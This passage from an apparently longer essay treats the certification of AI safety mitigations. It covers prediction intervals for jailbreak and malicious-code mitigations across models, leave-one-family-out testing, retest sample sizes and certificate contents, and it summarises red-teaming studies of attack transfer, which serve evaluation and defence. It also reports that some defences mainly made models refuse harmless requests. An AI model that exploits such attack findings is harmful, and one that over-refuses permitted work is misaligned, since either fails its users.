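The researchers give exact changes for only five of the 13 models: −8.98 for o4-mini, −2.86 for Grok-4, −0.81 for GPT-4o, +0.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and +5.30 for Kimi-K2. Whatever the other eight changes were, these five imply a standard deviation of at least 3.0 across all 13 models, so 3.94 is plausible.

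A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If the new model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 12 in 14 chance (86%) of falling between o4-mini and Kimi-K2, and a 1 in 14 chance of doing worse than Kimi-K2. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* proposes also reporting the share of new cases likely to benefit or be harmed. The formula above implies that the prompt would make nearly 40% of new models less safe.

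However, some or all of this variation may be sampling noise. If the two runs are separate samples, the change measured on one model has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which is larger than the observed change of 3.94 points. Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the noise, but the published figures don't show by how much.

Higgins and colleagues warn against forecasting from the raw variation for this reason. Their formula estimates the variation in the true effects, $\tau$, after removing the noise:

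$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average and $\mathrm{SE}(\hat{\mu})$ is its standard error. The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ is slightly larger than before, 2.20 for 13 models, to allow for uncertainty about $\tau$. The forecast depends heavily on how much noise one assumes:

| Assumed noise in each model's change | Estimated true variation | Forecast for the true change on a new model |
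|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points | −10 to +8 |
| 3 points | 2.6 points | −7 to +5 |
| 4.4 points | None | −4 to +1 |

Zong and colleagues ran every task three times, so they may already have the data to estimate the noise. None of the three forecasts supports making the prompt compulsory without further tests, because the widest allows serious harm on a new model and even the narrowest allows only a small benefit.

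The effects of Liu and colleagues' reminder about malicious code are hard to predict because they vary widely between models, not because of noise. Across ten models, they ranged from zero to 92 points, with an average of about 35 and a standard deviation of 34. The prediction formula gives a range from −45 to +114 points, and the upper end is impossible because no mitigation can prevent more than 100% of cases. The formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve, an assumption that *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* examines. These effects don't follow one, since two were above 80 points and six were below 30. The ranking method gives a 9 in 11 chance that the effect on the next model falls between zero and 92 points. That range is possible, but too wide to be much use.

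### Which models the forecast covers

The 13 models come from only eight developers, and four of the models are OpenAI's. Models from the same developer may respond alike, so the 13 may provide less information than 13 unrelated models would. Treating them as eight models, with the same average and standard deviation, widens the forecast only slightly, to between −11 and +9 points.

A more serious problem is that the new model may differ from the tested ones in ways that affect the result. Higgins and colleagues require the cases to be "exchangeable", which means that nothing known in advance suggests a larger effect in one case than in another. That is doubtful here, because all four downloadable models were among the six that got worse with the prompt. A random selection of six would have had only a 2% chance of including all four. A company with a new downloadable model should therefore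 expect a worse result than the overall average suggests, but four models are too few for a separate forecast for downloadable models.

Small samples also make the variation between models hard to estimate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and warns that its estimate of this variation is very imprecise. With six models, even if the effects follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one.

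### Keeping one family aside

A developer can get better evidence about unfamiliar models through leave-one-family-out testing. A developer with models from six families sets one family aside, chooses the wording, layer, strength and every other setting using the other five, and measures the effect on the sixth. It repeats this with each family in turn. Each result measures the mitigation's performance on a family that wasn't used to choose its settings, and the developer can use all six to calculate a prediction interval with $k = 6$.

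The developer must not adjust anything after seeing the result on the excluded family. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) shows how to choose settings under this rule. The researchers built detectors of harmful agent behaviour and tested them on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained the detector on the other five and chose its settings by leaving out each of those five in turn. If a mitigation needs tuning on every model, the developer can tune it on the excluded family too, but only by a procedure fixed in advance and with attacks that are not in the final test.

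Results can be much worse under this kind of test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained detectors on four datasets about rule compliance and tested them on seven about safety. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.78 to 0.98 for detectors trained on the same kind of data as the test. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

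The ranking of methods can also change. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), one simple detector trailed more elaborate ones by 0.043 in ordinary tests but matched one of them when the researchers excluded a whole benchmark from training. These three studies set aside test data, not model families, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well mitigations transfer.

Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how hard it is to predict the reminder's effect on a new model family. Suppose someone had predicted its effect on each model from the average effect on other developers' models. They would have predicted 28 points for Gemini-3-Pro, where the true figure was 92, and 43 points for Seed-OSS, where it was zero. Across the ten models, the average error would have been 31 points, nearly as large as the average effect.

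Families can also be hard to separate. The 82 models in Helm and colleagues' experiment include one from DeepSeek and one from NVIDIA, both built on Meta's Llama. A test that excluded only Meta's own models would leave these two in the development set, so developers should group models by ancestry as well as by company.

### Predicting from similar behaviour

Helm and colleagues tried to predict a model's vulnerability from how similar its answers are to those of models already tested. They need no access to the weights. They send the same prompts to every model and use a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models $f$ and $g$ over $m$ prompts is

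$$D(f,g) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\lVert \mu_j(f) - \mu_j(g)\right\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_j(f)$ is the average list for model $f$'s answers to prompt $j$. The researchers then place all the models on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible, and estimate a new model's attack success rate from its neighbours on the map.

They tested the method on 79 models and 2,622 prompts, repeatedly treating 50 randomly chosen models as already tested and the other 29 as new. The best results came from combining the map with a direct count of successful attacks on the new model. With 50 prompts, this combination scored 0.94 at finding the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25.

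The map contributed little once the researchers had a moderate number of direct results. Adding it to the direct count reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. A company that can send 50 attacks to its model therefore has little need for the map.

The researchers also used the map to choose their defences, which were example refusals placed before the user's prompt. On the 30 models where they could compare the two methods, they tested a defence taken from the nearest model on the map against one from the same provider. Measured using a judge that searches for refusal phrases, the nearest model's defence reduced attack success by 32.7 points and the same provider's by 28.6. Measured using a judge that assesses the content of the answers, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, a difference of only 0.9.

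A single default defence might work as well as one chosen by similarity. On the 15 models that received every candidate defence, the best single example reduced attack success by 28.2 points, while choosing by similarity reduced it by 27.6. With the other judge, the reduction was 15.0 points for both. Nobody could have known beforehand which example would be best, but the result suggests that finding a good example matters more than matching it to the model. Helm and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

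Transferred defences became less effective as the distance between models grew, so they may work poorly on a new model that differs greatly from those already tested. Most of the 82 models formed one large group, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 Productivity and GLM-5 formed a small separate group, and a new model could be equally unusual. The experiments also never held out all of a provider's models, so a "new" model from OpenAI or Google usually had several related models among those already tested. The results may therefore be too optimistic for a company's first model.

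The examples used in the defences seem mainly to have made models refuse more of everything. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as refusals of harmless requests rose, even on the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples.

A regulator could still use the distance to decide how much testing a model needs. A model far from every tested one would need a full test, while one close to several tested models might need less. Closeness alone would not be enough to certify a model. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026), which predicts models' scores on questions they have not answered, warns that such predictions should not replace direct tests on representative data.

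### What a short retest can prove

Some transfer failures are large enough for a very short test to reveal. In a test of 20 malicious-code cases, Gemini-3-Pro would typically behave unsafely in about 19 without Liu and colleagues' reminder and in at most one with it. Seed-OSS would behave unsafely in about 18 with or without the reminder.

Smaller effects need far more cases. If 40% of attacks succeed without a mitigation, a tester needs about 80 attacks in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20%, and about 350 to detect a drop to 30%. Detecting a drop of 1.2 points, the average for Zong and colleagues' prompt, would take about 25,000. (These figures treat the two runs as separate samples.)

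Showing that the residual rate is low is a different task, and it needs only the run with the mitigation. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. The test can allow a few failures if it is longer:

| Failures allowed | Attempts to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
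| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of attempts in advance. Someone who keeps adding attempts until the model passes will approve too many unsafe models.

Short tests also reject many models that meet the standard. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time. Its developer might prefer to pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

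The 300 attempts also need to be reasonably independent. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that prompt choice explained more of the variation in results than model choice. Sending 30 prompts ten times each therefore provides much weaker evidence than sending 300 different prompts. If repeated results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts from those 30 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones.

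Even a large test covers only the kinds of case it includes. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that one model's rate of unsafe answers could differ by more than 50% between languages. English was the safest language for the downloadable models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. An English-only test could therefore overstate one model's safety in other languages and understate another's.

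### The exact version

A certificate has to identify one version of a model, because even models built in the same way can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 collections of pre-training data and three small models trained on each, which differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each of the resulting 150 models and collected 20 answers to each prompt.

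Pairs of models from the same pre-training run agreed closely on which prompts worked, with an average correlation of 0.98. The average was 0.81 for pairs from separate runs on the same data, not much higher than the 0.78 for pairs from runs on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only the data.

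Repeating a pre-training run with the same seed did not fully reproduce the model's weaknesses either. The correlation between the two runs' weaknesses was below 1, at 0.84, probably because small differences in how the chips carry out calculations add up during training. A developer that retrains a model from scratch therefore has to look for new attacks, even if it changes nothing on purpose.

These models had only about a billion weights each, and the study measured their vulnerability, not the effect of an added mitigation. The high correlation within a pre-training run also doesn't show that post-training updates are harmless, because the two rounds of safety training used the same examples in a different order, and a real update usually changes the examples.

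Chang and colleagues used a model's answers to 50 random prompts to identify which of 75 candidate pre-training runs it came from, and were right 98% of the time. An inspector could use a similar test to check whether a company had replaced the certified model with one from a different run. The test would not detect new post-training, so the inspector would still need the version records.

### What a certificate should contain

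A workable certificate would cover one mitigation on one version of a model, with stated settings. This example, with invented results, is for a reminder about malicious code:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Mitigation | The full text of the reminder and its position in the system prompt |
| Model | The name, the dated version and a checksum (a short code that changes if the weights change) |
| Settings | The rest of the system prompt, reasoning mode, temperature, tools, filters, host and weight format |
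| Test | 400 cases in two languages, half of them from new attacks on this model, and the judge's error rate on answers checked by people |
| Rate without the mitigation | 360 of 400 unsafe (90%) |
| Rate with the mitigation | 20 of 400 unsafe (5%; 95% interval 3% to 8%) |
| Effect | 85 points (95% interval 81 to 89) |
| Side effects | Refusals of harmless tasks rise from 2% to 4% |
| Retest | After any change listed on the certificate, or after one year |

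The settings take up a lot of space because they can change the result. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's model in two configurations. One ran on Moonshot's own service with reasoning and a filter on. The other ran on another company's computers with compressed weights, no reasoning and no filter. The audit also tested three other companies' models over the same period, which helps to show whether a difference comes from the model or the test. But the two configurations differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show what the filter contributed. Certifying the filter would require two runs that differed only in the filter.

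The judge's error rate can matter as much as the number of cases. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the automatic judge recorded an average attack success rate of 53%, which the researchers corrected to 28% after a check against human labels. A certificate based on the judge alone would have reported nearly twice the corrected rate.

The retest should depend on what changed. New weights, whether from pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning, should trigger a full test that includes a search for new attacks. For a change to the system prompt, reasoning mode, tools or filters, the company could repeat the original cases with and without the mitigation. Changing the system prompt alone can greatly change a model's vulnerability, as Helm and colleagues found with a Gemma model. If the product adds a new language, or someone discovers a new kind of attack, the tester should add cases to cover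 it. Moving the same weights to another host might need only a short check.

A certificate for a hosted model should lapse when the provider withdraws the certified version, because nobody can check the result after that. Some of the versions that Helm and colleagues tested are already no longer available.

### What it would cost and who could pay

Simple tests are cheap. Helm and colleagues spent about $1,000 on roughly 1.5 million calls to commercial services. At that average price, sending all 2,622 of their prompts to one model with and without a mitigation would cost about $3.50. The average is low partly because the researchers limited the length of answers and largely left the most expensive models out of the costliest part of the experiment, so testing one of those models would cost more. Testing agents costs more still, because each case can take dozens of steps and needs a safe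 environment to run in.

People's time is likely to be the larger expense. Someone has to write realistic cases, look for new attacks and check the judge. Chang and colleagues had two people label 1,200 answers each. At one minute per answer, the two would need 40 hours in total for one check on four models.

It makes sense for the developer to pay to test mitigations built into the model, because it has the version without them and can spread the cost over all its customers. A company that adds its own system prompt, filter or fine-tuning should pay to test those additions, because the developer can't know how every customer will use the model.

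That could be a heavy burden for a small firm, such as a clinic with an appointment assistant. A regulator or trade association could reduce it by maintaining a shared bank of cases and a judge that people have already checked. The clinic would then need to test only its own settings and a few cases specific to its work. The developer could also offer ready-made, certified configurations, and a clinic that used one unchanged would need no new test of the mitigation.

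A tester whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose and pay the tester. The fee could rise with the number of users or the seriousness of the risk, so that a small research model would cost less to certify than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.
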